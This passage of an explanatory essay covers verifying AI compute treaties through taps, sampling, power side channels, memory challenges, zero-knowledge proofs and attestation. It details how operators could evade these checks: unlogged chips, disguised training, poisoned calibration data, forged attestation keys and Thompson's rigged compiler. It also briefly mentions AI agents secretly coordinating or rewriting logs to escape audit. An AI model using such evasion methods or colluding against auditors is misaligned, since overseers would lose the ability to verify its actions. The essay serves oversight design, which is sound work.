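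One remedy is to accept small differences. Cankaya cites DiFR, a method that runs the claimed text back through the declared model and tests statistically whether that model could have produced it. This is efficient, but the tolerance means an operator could smuggle out information by choosing among several acceptable outputs. The three computers in the guarded room might also classify a borderline case differently.

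Cankaya prefers to reproduce the original exactly, including its rounding errors. This requires the operator to avoid operations whose order depends on which unit finishes first. The operator also has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number. With this information, another computer can imitate the original order of additions, even on a different kind of hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3-4B, a small model, using a program that was not optimized for speed. It is still unknown how much this method would slow the checks with a faster program.

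### What 300 checks can catch

A verifier doesn't have to rerun everything. Suppose 1% of the declared jobs are false, and that a false job always fails its check. Each randomly chosen job then has a 99% chance of being true, so the chance that 300 of them are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one false job is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

| Jobs checked | Chance of catching a 1% rate of false jobs | Chance of catching a 0.1% rate |
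|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of jobs, so 300 checks work as well for a billion jobs as for a million. This is why random sampling takes so little work at large scale. If the operator uses 100 of its 10,000 chips for training and logs their work as inference, about 1% of its entries are false. With 300 checks a day, the chance that it goes undetected for three days is about 1 in 8,500.

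The operator can easily avoid this by leaving the 100 chips out of the log. Every entry for the other 9,900 chips is then true, so the rate of false jobs is zero and the chance of catching one is 1 − 1³⁰⁰ = 0. Checking three million jobs would not improve it. This is a numerical example of Zhao's lemma, since a sample drawn from the operator's list can contain only what the operator listed.

Taps help because they hash everything that crosses the cable and let the verifier sample from those hashes, including ones that the manifest does not account for. If the hidden chips fetch training data from outside the pod, the verifier can challenge the hashes of that data.

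This protection depends on traffic crossing a tap, and 100 chips fit inside one pod. If the training data was already on the pod's disks when the taps were installed, the chips could train a model without sending any traffic through a tap. Larger training runs spread over many pods and would be easier to notice. But legitimate runs of that size are harder to monitor, because the links between pods carry far more data. Cankaya expects taps on those links to need random sampling of the light itself.

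### What the taps leave to trust

Even a successful hidden run is of limited use if the model can't leave the pod. The operator might try to send it out by radio, by sound, or as tiny variations in the current on the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming can keep such leaks below kilobits per second much more easily than they can stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 250 years to send out. But the same leak could carry about 125 characters of text per second, enough to question the hidden model and read its answers. Cankaya lists as an open question how much secret AI use a given leak would allow.

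The design also depends on people. Guards and cameras have to monitor who enters the building and what equipment they touch, and inspectors have to examine the splitters, cables and enclosures. Each side has to trust its own simple computers. Somebody has to install everything correctly, a problem the draft leaves for later work, and the verifier has to know that the data centre exists. The design therefore replaces trust in a chip maker with trust in guards, glass fibre and each side's own engineers. That is probably better for two rival states, because each can send its own people to check.

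Harack and colleagues propose a similar design from a policy perspective, with single-purpose verification devices in the data centres and a separate data centre that both states have verified. They think such a scheme is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

### Measuring power

A current probe can provide some evidence of what happens inside a pod. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the current dips when the chip regularly stops its heaviest arithmetic to update the model's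 weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The hardest to detect hid brief updates to a small part of the model among long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

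Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of GPU to test whether the current matched the work the operator had declared. The verifier first records the current on the operator's chip during approved work and later flags anything that looks different, so it doesn't have to guess how the operator might cheat. Across five disguises, the check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained hidden training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

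At face value, that rate would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour across 10,000 chips. The rate is very uncertain, because the chip was active for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. An alarm shows only that the work differed from what was declared, so permitted software that nobody had declared would also set it off. Kimpson tested one model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

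A treaty may not allow a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, consider a single meter for the whole building. A large training run alternates about once a second between computing and exchanging results, and the building's power rises and falls with it. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing.

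These results don't apply to the 100 hidden chips. In the simulations, the training run accounts for 90% of the peak power of the AI work, and the background includes a few small training runs even when the operator is honest.

The meter is even weaker as a measure of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy an operation uses varies. On an NVIDIA A100, the same 16-bit arithmetic took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the numbers involved. An operator could run its declared work at the low end of this range, let the verifier assume it was at the high end, and use the difference for hidden work.

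In the worst case, a perfect power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. Real schedules may never reach this upper bound, but the researchers constructed one that hid at least 0.41 times the capacity. With the tightest restrictions, which include rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, the bound falls to 0.059. If that fraction applied to the 10,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the capacity of 590 of them, enough to reach the draft treaty's threshold in about 20 days. Power readings can therefore reveal suspicious patterns, but they can't track total computation closely enough to enforce a limit on it.

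### Questions with a deadline

Training also needs memory, which the verifier can try to fill. In a memory challenge, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, which can't be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the answers. A machine that kept 1% of its memory for a hidden model would lack about 1% of the pieces, so by the same arithmetic as before, 300 requests would expose it about 95% of the time.

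The deadline is meant to stop the machine from fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere. Cankaya gives about 100 nanoseconds for reading a server's own memory, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for reading another server's memory over a fast network and about 3,000 for a very fast disk. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks hours. Passing the test shows that the machine had no room for another model at that moment, but not what it did before or afterwards. Frequent tests would, however, make a long training run very awkward to hide.

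Researchers have developed most of these techniques on small devices. In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), a separate processor generates a new random challenge for each test and sends it to the verifier's microcontroller, so the device under test can't predict which parts of its memory it will have to read. The verifier compares the response time with a baseline it measured earlier. If the result is doubtful, the verifier sends more challenges or makes each one longer, which magnifies any delay.

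The main weakness is that a device could cheat with help from another machine. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), until 2019 every software-based protocol for proving that a device has erased its memory assumed that the device was isolated during the test. Some later protocols use timing to rule out a distant helper, but in a data centre the helper could be in the next rack. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

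A related method tests whether a GPU is busy. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send GPUs several kinds of puzzle. One needs a large search that many units can share, another is a series of steps that must run in order, and a third uses the matrix multiplication that dominates AI work. If a hidden job is competing for the same chip, the answers should arrive late. Monfared and colleagues consider the case where neither the GPU nor its host computer is trustworthy, and they describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. The puzzles also use power and take time away from legitimate work.

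### Proofs that hide the model

The guarded room is necessary because checking a computation usually requires seeing it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can instead prove that the weights it committed to produced a given output, without revealing those weights. Cankaya's second plan is to replace the guarded room with these proofs once they take little enough computation to be practical.

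Proofs of inference are quickly becoming faster to produce. Cankaya reports that the 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. Solberg's Sable, also on one GPU, proves 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself, so Gloria Z's estimate of several orders of magnitude no longer holds for the fastest systems. Proving is still much slower on ordinary processors. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57.1 tokens a minute on one, for a model with only 0.27 billion weights.

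Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. The 300 checks in the sampling example would cost about $19 and take one GPU less than eight hours.

Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. So for now, the system suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400.7 billion weights at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. But by default, each FlashProve proof checks only one output token, the one that follows a stretch of 1,024 tokens.

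Both systems deal with rounding by doing the model's arithmetic in whole numbers, which give the same result in any order. The operator then has to serve customers this whole-number version. In Solberg's tests with the 32-billion-weight model, its first choice of token matched the original's in 86.3% of positions. The practical loss may be small, since whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

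Zero-knowledge proofs also rely on assumptions, but these are about mathematics rather than the operator's honesty. For example, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, can hide the model only if nobody can distinguish the output of a standard encryption method from random numbers. The proofs can show that a declared job was genuine, but like recomputation, they can't reveal jobs the operator never declared, because nobody will ask for proofs of them.

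### A test for nuclear warheads

Zero-knowledge proofs can also be physical. An arms inspector may need to confirm that an object in a sealed container is a real warhead, while its owner refuses to reveal the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a solution in *Nature*. The inspector compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each into a set of detectors.

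The pattern of neutrons would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count. Suppose the agreed total for each detector is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets 370 neutrons through to one detector and 520 to another. The owner sets the starting counts to 630 and 480. If the object is genuine, both detectors finish at about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that let 450 neutrons through to the first detector would leave it at 1,080.

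The owner could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the fake. The owner therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the template and which on the object. If the owner prepares one set for the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will use it on the template, where the totals will be wrong. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about 1 in 1,000. The detectors contain no electronics that either side would have to trust. Neutrons leave visible bubbles in a gel, and the inspector counts them. The 2014 results came from simulations, but Glaser, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2016 on objects without nuclear material.

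Cankaya's design follows the same principles. The operator has to commit before the verifier makes a random choice, and the parts that both sides rely on are simple enough for both to inspect. Comparison against a template is harder to transfer, because a warhead stays the same from day to day and needs only one template, while a data centre runs different jobs every second. Kimpson likens recordings of approved work to the warhead template and notes that the difficult part in both cases is showing that the template is authentic. The warhead test also covers only the warheads that the owner presents, just as sampling covers only the jobs that the operator declares.

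### The experimenter's regress

A sensor reading is also a record. The probe turns a current into numbers, software turns the numbers into a verdict, and somebody stores the result. Outside measurement therefore doesn't really refute premise 1, because the verifier still consults a record. It is a stronger reply to premise 3, because it changes who writes the record. The operator doesn't control the probe, but it does control the current that the probe measures, and it may also control the examples that the verifier uses to interpret the readings.

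Kimpson tested how much bad examples could weaken the monitor. The monitor models declared work from one set of recordings and uses a second set to calculate how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 in the second set, the detection rate for the best-hidden training run fell to zero. This failure would have been hard to notice, because declared work raised no extra alarms and the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary, undisguised training. A similar failure could happen by accident. When the second set included recordings of the idle chip but the first did not, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes.

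The sociologist Harry Collins called the general problem the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, and other physicists built detectors and found none. To know whose detector worked, they needed to know whether there were waves to detect, and to know that, they needed a working detector. Calibration didn't settle this on its own. Weber's method was worse than his critics' at picking up artificial test pulses, but he could reply that real waves might have a different shape. Kimpson's monitor has the same problem, because success at flagging ordinary training does not show that it would flag disguised training.

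The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a way out of such circles in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometer makers assumed that their fluids expanded evenly with heat, which they couldn't check without a reliable thermometer. They made progress anyway by starting with rough standards and correcting them. For example, they treated the boiling point of water as fixed, built better thermometers on that basis, and used them to study how the boiling point varied. In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested each type of thermometer by checking whether instruments of that type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air.

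A verifier can improve its instruments by testing them on its own chips, where it knows what is running, with both ordinary and disguised training. It can also record approved work over several days as its reference. In one of Kimpson's tests, a reference recorded in a few minutes of a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

Unlike Regnault's thermometers, an operator can deliberately behave differently during calibration and afterwards, and repeated measurement won't correct for that. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings and make sure that no training takes place during them. The probe isn't calibrated yet at that stage, so the verifier would need other evidence that no training is taking place, such as a memory challenge that leaves no room on the chip for a second job.

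## The case for many independent layers in place of a final one

No one could rely on the calibration of Kimpson's current probe without another kind of evidence. Supporters of layered verification would base the whole system on this mutual support. They accept that a determined operator might defeat any single check, but they don't think the verifier therefore needs a perfect final check. An operator hiding a training job would have to make the chips' signed reports, the network traffic, the power readings and the staff's accounts all fit its declaration, and each separate source makes the lie harder to maintain.

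This view rejects premise 5 of the regress argument, that adding records changes nothing. Although the premise is true when all the records take their content from the operator's first entry, adding records does make a difference when they derive from the event itself by different routes.

### Six ways to catch the same violation

The fullest plan of this kind is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's task into four parts:

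- checking that the jobs the operator declared ran as described
- checking that those jobs comply with the rules
- checking that known data centres run no large undeclared jobs
- checking that there are no hidden data centres

They describe six layers, each a set of similar methods that covers all four parts, so that one complete layer could verify compliance without the others. Suppose the operator declares only inference but secretly uses 3,000 of its 10,000 chips to train a new model.

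| Layer | How it could reveal the training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips sign a certificate for every job, including the training, and the operator can't suppress it | The operator may break the chips' security |
| Network taps | The traffic between chips doesn't fit the declared jobs | Tapping every link would require redesigned hardware next to the chips |
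| Analogue sensors, with reruns of sampled jobs | The chips draw more power than the declared jobs need | Readings give only a rough estimate of the computation |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee who has seen the declaration tells inspectors that it is false | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Employees' accounts conflict | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | A rival's spies or intercepted messages reveal the job | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

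Hidden data centres need different methods. Chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval, or inspectors could track a sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. The three layers that rely on people need no special method, since an employee can report a secret building as easily as a secret computing job.

The example uses 3,000 chips because Baker and colleagues limit their plan to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The 100 hidden chips in earlier examples fall below that scale. Chip features and taps might still reveal them, but they could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and so few people would need to know about them that there might be no whistleblower. A hundred chips could still reach the draft treaty's threshold within a year, so an agreement with a limit that strict could not rely on all six layers.

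Layers can also protect one another. To bypass the chips' security, a state might need people to find a flaw, open the servers or alter a design at the factory, and any of them could reveal the effort. A specialist in chip manufacturing told the researchers that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design. Developing a leading model also takes many people. The papers describing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, respectively.

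A government could set up the staff-based layers quickly, but nobody knows how reliable they would be, and AI that automates engineering will reduce the number of people who could reveal a violation. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that operators could probably get round the technical layers until research made substantial progress. They also describe the six layers as only "largely" independent. Whistleblowing, interviews and much human intelligence all depend on somebody who knows about the violation, so a state that confines that knowledge to twenty closely watched people weakens all three at once.

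The technical layers can also share a weakness. A verifier that reruns jobs may want to use the same type of chip as the operator, and a hidden flaw in that type could then corrupt both the chips' own reports and the reruns. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts.

### Three records with a shared cause of failure

Suppose three records each have a 0.1 chance of failing to reveal a violation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a model from reliability engineering to show what happens when the failures are not independent.

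In this model, a shared cause makes every record fail together with probability g. When the shared cause is absent, each record fails separately with probability q. A single record's total chance of failure is then

p = g + (1 − g)q.

If half of each record's failures come from the shared cause, g is 0.05. For p to equal 0.1, q has to be about 0.053. The chance that all three records fail is

g + (1 − g)q³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05.

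That is about 50 times the figure for independent records, and adding more records of the same kind hardly changes it.

| Number of records | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half the failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.050 |

A fourth record that also fails one time in ten, but is unaffected by the shared cause, would cut the joint risk from 0.05 to 0.005. Adding it would help the verifier far more than adding a hundred records of the kind it already has.

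A formula from survey sampling expresses the same loss as an effective number of independent records:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of records and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that always coincide. In the example ρ is about 0.47, so three records are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or about 1.5, independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.1 here, so adding more records with the same correlation cannot raise it above that.

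Correlations this large occur in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent ones, which by the formula implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were grading text, so an auditing panel might do better or worse. The problem also predates shared AI models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 versions of a program, written separately by different people from one specification, failed together much more often than independence would predict.

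How much a larger panel would help depends on why reviewers miss the same faults, as well as how often. They may share a component, or some faults may be hard for everybody. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models that match the AI judges' correlation, with a 10% miss rate. Nine reviewers all miss a fault 4.64% of the time if a shared cause explains the correlation, but 0.94% of the time if the faults vary in difficulty. Tests on pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these explanations, so a verifier has to test panels of at least three.

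The model also assumes failures are accidental, but a dishonest operator will look for the shared cause and try to trigger it. If one administrator's password can alter the agent's log, the approval log and the mail gateway's log, anyone who has it can make all three agree. For each pair of records, an auditor should therefore ask which single person, password, program or supplier could falsify both.

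### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander turn this question into three scales, each from 0 to 3. They grade who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence without detection. The second scale matters most when the auditor is an AI agent, since an agent built on the same model as the system it audits may overlook the same faults.

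| Grade | Evidence | Tampering it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Any |
| 1 | A log that the provider controls and the agent can't edit | Changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed entries in a Merkle log whose roots outsiders have witnessed | False entries that the provider wrote before committing to them |
| 3 | Records made inside a TEE, or with a cryptographic proof of the computation | A compromise of the TEE or its root of trust |

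These grades measure resistance to tampering, not completeness. In Zhao's example, the signed log omitted a fourth email but could have earned grade 2 with an outside witness. The mail gateway's ordinary log, which revealed the email, would apparently have earned grade 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask for a separate statement of what each record covers.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on the three scales. If a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit scores 3 on the first scale. But if that auditor uses the audited company's model to read the agent's own account of its actions, the audit scores 0 on the other two scales and therefore 0 overall. The lowest grade decides because one weakness is enough for someone to get an undeserved pass. A captured auditor can sign anything, and false evidence can mislead even an honest auditor.

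The weakest-link rule is consistent with the case for layers, in which one strong record can make up for a weak one, because the two apply to different situations. Layers help when several records could each reveal the same violation, since the operator has to defeat all of them. For example, three independent layers that each have a 50% chance of detecting a hidden job will together detect it 87.5% of the time. The weakest-link rule applies when the operator can choose between violations, because it will choose the one least likely to be detected.

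Baker and colleagues apply this second rule to the four parts of the verifier's task. If inspectors have a 99% chance of detecting cheating in known data centres but a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, a rational operator will build a hidden one. The chance of catching it is then 20%, and another layer of checks on the known sites won't improve it. (This ignores operators that commit a small violation in each part and add them up.)

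The percentages in *Who Audits Whom* warrant more caution than its rules. In the abstract's example, a company's internal audit team checks the provider's logs with a second agent built on the same family of models as the first. The team finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, and none in half of the fault classes. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the 5.9% from assumptions and did not observe any such audit. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses come from components it shares with the first, which leaves it a 9.9% chance of catching a fault the first one missed. They also assumed that the team reports 60% of what it finds, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%.

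Other values they consider plausible give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zero comes from a further assumption that two kinds of fault can be found only in tamper-evident records: an operator rewriting the log and agents secretly coordinating. They warn against treating any of these figures as detection rates for real systems.

Their calculations also show that a higher overall grade doesn't always mean better fault detection. In these calculations, an internal team with a different model and attested evidence earns only grade 1, because it answers to the company's own management, yet it detects 51.6% of faults in the worst fault class. An audit with grade 2 on every scale, their proposed minimum for high-risk systems, detects 45.8%. A level on one scale isn't worth the same as a level on another, so an audit report should publish all three grades, as they recommend, to show readers which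 part is weak.

### Guarding the guardians

Economists have a version of the regress about people whose job is to watch others. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) replies that many rules are enforced fairly well and describes several ways a series of guards can end.

Some devices need no guard, such as spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Some honest people have the power to make others behave. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they are rare but real. Voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corrupt police, and have reason to, because the police are supposed to protect them. Ambition can also be enough to make people act against corruption. In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials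 organised a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

AI audits have a counterpart to each. A glass splitter that both sides can inspect, like the spikes, doesn't depend on anyone's honesty to work, although somebody still has to check its installation. An auditor who would rather lose a client than sign a false report is an intervenor. Customers and regulators could act as the voters if they can replace the auditor and would suffer from a bad audit. Under a treaty, the rival state's own interest gives its inspectors a reason to look hard for violations. It may also tempt them to spy or make false accusations, so the operator will want checks on them too.

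Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. Every guard is watched, so no fourth is needed. The circle works only if being watched makes a guard honest. If all three agree to share the treasure, each has a reason to protect the others. Three audit firms that review one another's work would face the same risk, particularly if they depended on the same few AI companies for business.

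Even in an honest arrangement, auditors may get lazy. An auditor who always reports "no violations" may be examining a well-run company, or may have stopped looking. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a contract that gives monitors a reason to do the work even when nobody else can see what they saw. The employer secretly tells a worker to break the rules now and then, and makes the monitor's pay depend on reporting it. The monitor can't distinguish planted violations from real ones, and so has a reason to look for both. The employer has to tolerate a small amount of deliberate rule-breaking, so the workers' conduct only comes close to the ideal, an outcome economists call virtual enforcement.

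Suppose a proper audit costs an auditor $10,000 in staff time, and a regulator plants a violation in one audit out of 20. An auditor who does no work and always reports "clean" saves $200,000 over 20 audits and misses one planted violation. The penalty for missing it therefore has to exceed $200,000. The contract also has to penalise false alarms, since an auditor could catch every planted violation by reporting a violation in every audit.

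Planting has a second advantage in an AI audit, because the regulator knows what happened. The regulator could have an unapproved email sent from the agent's account, then check whether the log contains it and whether the auditor reports it. This directly tests the gap between the record and the event. If the log drops emails at random, a few hundred planted emails would probably be enough to detect even a 1% loss, as with sampled jobs.

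The method fails if the operator can recognise the planted emails, or if it hides only one kind of email and the planted ones are of another kind. Planting is also harder under a treaty, because a state won't let a rival start a forbidden job on its chips. The verifier could still test its own analysts by running disguised training on its own hardware without telling them.

Measurements from planted faults could also replace the assumed numbers in the common-cause model. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose putting known faults into test agents and counting how often several auditors miss the same ones. Until somebody does this, nobody can say how many independent auditors a panel of AI auditors is equivalent to.

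### Layers inside one machine

Inspectors, taps and whistleblowers can be independent of one another, but checks inside a single server all run on the same hardware. *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* (Rowe, 2016) proved how much layering can achieve within one server. Rowe uses "measurement" for any check one component makes on another, including a virus scan of a running system.

Take three programs above a hardware root of trust. The logger records an agent's emails, the scanner checks the logger, and the inspector checks the scanner. The root measures the inspector when the server starts. Suppose that on 10 March the operator altered the logger so that it skips some emails, and that the checks then ran in this order:

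- 1 March: the server starts, and the root measures the inspector.
- 22 March, 12:00:00: the verifier sends a nonce to request fresh checks.
- 12:00:01: the inspector checks the scanner.
- 12:00:04: the scanner checks the logger.

Every check reports that all is well. A sound scanner would have detected the altered logger, so the scanner must have been corrupt by 12:00:04. If it was still sound at 12:00:01, the operator corrupted it during the three seconds between the checks. If it was already corrupt at 12:00:01, a sound inspector would have detected that, so the inspector was corrupt too. The root found the inspector sound on 1 March, so in that case the operator corrupted it during the next three weeks.

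Rowe calls the general result the "recent or deep" theorem. It applies when the checks run from the bottom up, so that each program is checked before anyone relies on it, and no check reports a problem. An adversary who gets a corrupt component past its check must have either waited until something the check relied on had passed its own check and then corrupted it, or corrupted something a level deeper.

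The order of the checks is essential. Suppose the scanner checks the logger at 12:00:01 and the inspector checks the scanner at 12:00:04. The operator could have corrupted the scanner weeks earlier, let it approve the altered logger, and restored the original scanner in the three seconds between checks. Rowe notes that quickly restoring a program may be easier than quickly corrupting it.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

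- A sound checker in a sound environment never makes a mistake, while a corrupt one can always produce a convincing lie.
- No component depends on itself, even indirectly.
- The appraiser knows the order in which the checks took place.
- The adversary has not corrupted the root.

Real scanners do make mistakes, and Rowe says that circular dependencies are surprisingly common in working systems. The verifier also has to learn the order of the checks from the suspect machine. In a companion paper, *Bundling Evidence for Layered Attestation*, he found that some ways of storing the results in a TPM let an adversary pass off the wrong order as the right one. He proposed a storage method that still forces such an adversary to carry out a recent or deep corruption.

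The theorem also covers only components that are corrupt when the check takes place. The operator could restore the original logger just before 12:00:04 and alter it again a minute later. An auditor can make this harder by requesting checks often and at unpredictable times. Rejecting late answers also leaves less time for a recent corruption. The audit should also cover the programs that do the checking. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz et al., 2026) argues that attestation today mainly covers a few components of a system, and that a clever adversary could exploit such shallow evidence to mislead whoever relies on it.

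Rowe leaves out the possibility of a corrupt root, without claiming it can't happen, because a corrupt root would make every measurement above it worthless. More layers inside the server make cheating harder but still depend on the root, so a verifier who wants to do without a final layer needs some records that begin outside the server.

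## Whether anyone can check the hardware root itself

Rowe's theorem about layered checks assumes that nobody has corrupted the root, and outsiders can currently do little to confirm that. Even Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments (TEEs) to verify a treaty. A valid attestation quote rests on at least five assumptions.

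| Assumption | Who could make it false | What could happen then |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor keeps its certifying keys safe and uses them honestly | The vendor, a thief, or a government with power over the vendor | Machines that don't exist produce valid quotes |
| The chip's design has no backdoor or serious mistake | The vendor's engineers | The chip signs false measurements |
| The factory built the design it received | Factory staff, or anyone who intercepts the design files | Some or all of the chips sign false measurements |
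| The firmware that takes the measurements is sound | The vendor's programmers, or a rigged tool they used | The quote lists approved software while something else runs |
| The appraiser makes every check it should | The appraiser's programmers | Bad quotes pass |

### A certificate for a machine that does not exist

An appraiser never sees the chip, only a public key, the vendor's certificate for that key, and some data signed with the matching private key. Anyone who controls the vendor's certifying key can produce all of these on a laptop:

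1. Generate a new pair of keys.
2. Sign a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine GPU with a made-up serial number.
3. When the verifier sends a nonce, sign it together with the measurements of the approved software.

An appraiser will approve a machine that doesn't exist if the signature, certificate, nonce and measurements are all correct. Gloria Z points out that a copy of a real chip's private key would work just as well to fake a machine, and the vendors generated those keys themselves.

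In the data centre with 10,000 chips, an operator with this power could invent 100 chips that attest to inference while 100 real chips train a model. The verifier would receive 10,000 valid quotes, and an inspector who counted the chips in the building would also get 10,000.

How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. If the United States inspected a Chinese data centre full of NVIDIA chips, it would have little reason to suspect NVIDIA of helping the operator. China would have much more reason to suspect this if it inspected an American data centre. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on vendors from one country.

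One remedy is to require keys from more than one organisation, so that none can vouch for a chip alone. For example, a treaty could require a second certificate from the rival state's inspectors, who would sign it only after examining the chip. Certifying a machine that does not exist would then require both states to cooperate.

Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions (PUFs), which derive a key from accidental manufacturing differences between chips. In one common type, each memory cell settles on 0 or 1 at power-on, depending on tiny imbalances inside it. The pattern differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same each time the same chip starts. The chip corrects the few unstable cells and computes its private key from the rest, so the vendor never has to choose the key or hold a copy.

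A PUF doesn't stop anyone from inventing machines that don't exist, because a public key looks the same whether it came from a PUF or a laptop. Somebody still has to record which keys belong to real chips, but with PUFs the inspectors could compile that record themselves, without worrying that the vendor had kept copies of the private keys.

### Thompson's rigged compiler

Even if the keys are safe, the verifier also needs to know what the measured software does, and the usual way to find out is to read its source code. But the machine runs a binary, which a compiler produces from the source. The quote contains the binary's hash, so an auditor who reads only the source has to trust the compiler.

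Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how badly this can go wrong. He described an attack on the compiler for Unix, the operating system he had helped to create:

1. Change the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account. The source of the login program stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the trick.
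2. Add a second trick, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both tricks into the new compiler.
3. Compile this version once, install the binary, and delete both tricks from the source.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but every new compiler contains the tricks and every new login program accepts the password. Reading the source code will never reveal the attack. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have targeted a lower level, such as a processor's microcode (its built-in instructions), where a bug would be almost impossible to find.

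*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson carried out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and that the group never noticed. He had also rigged the disassembler, which the group might have used to inspect the binary.

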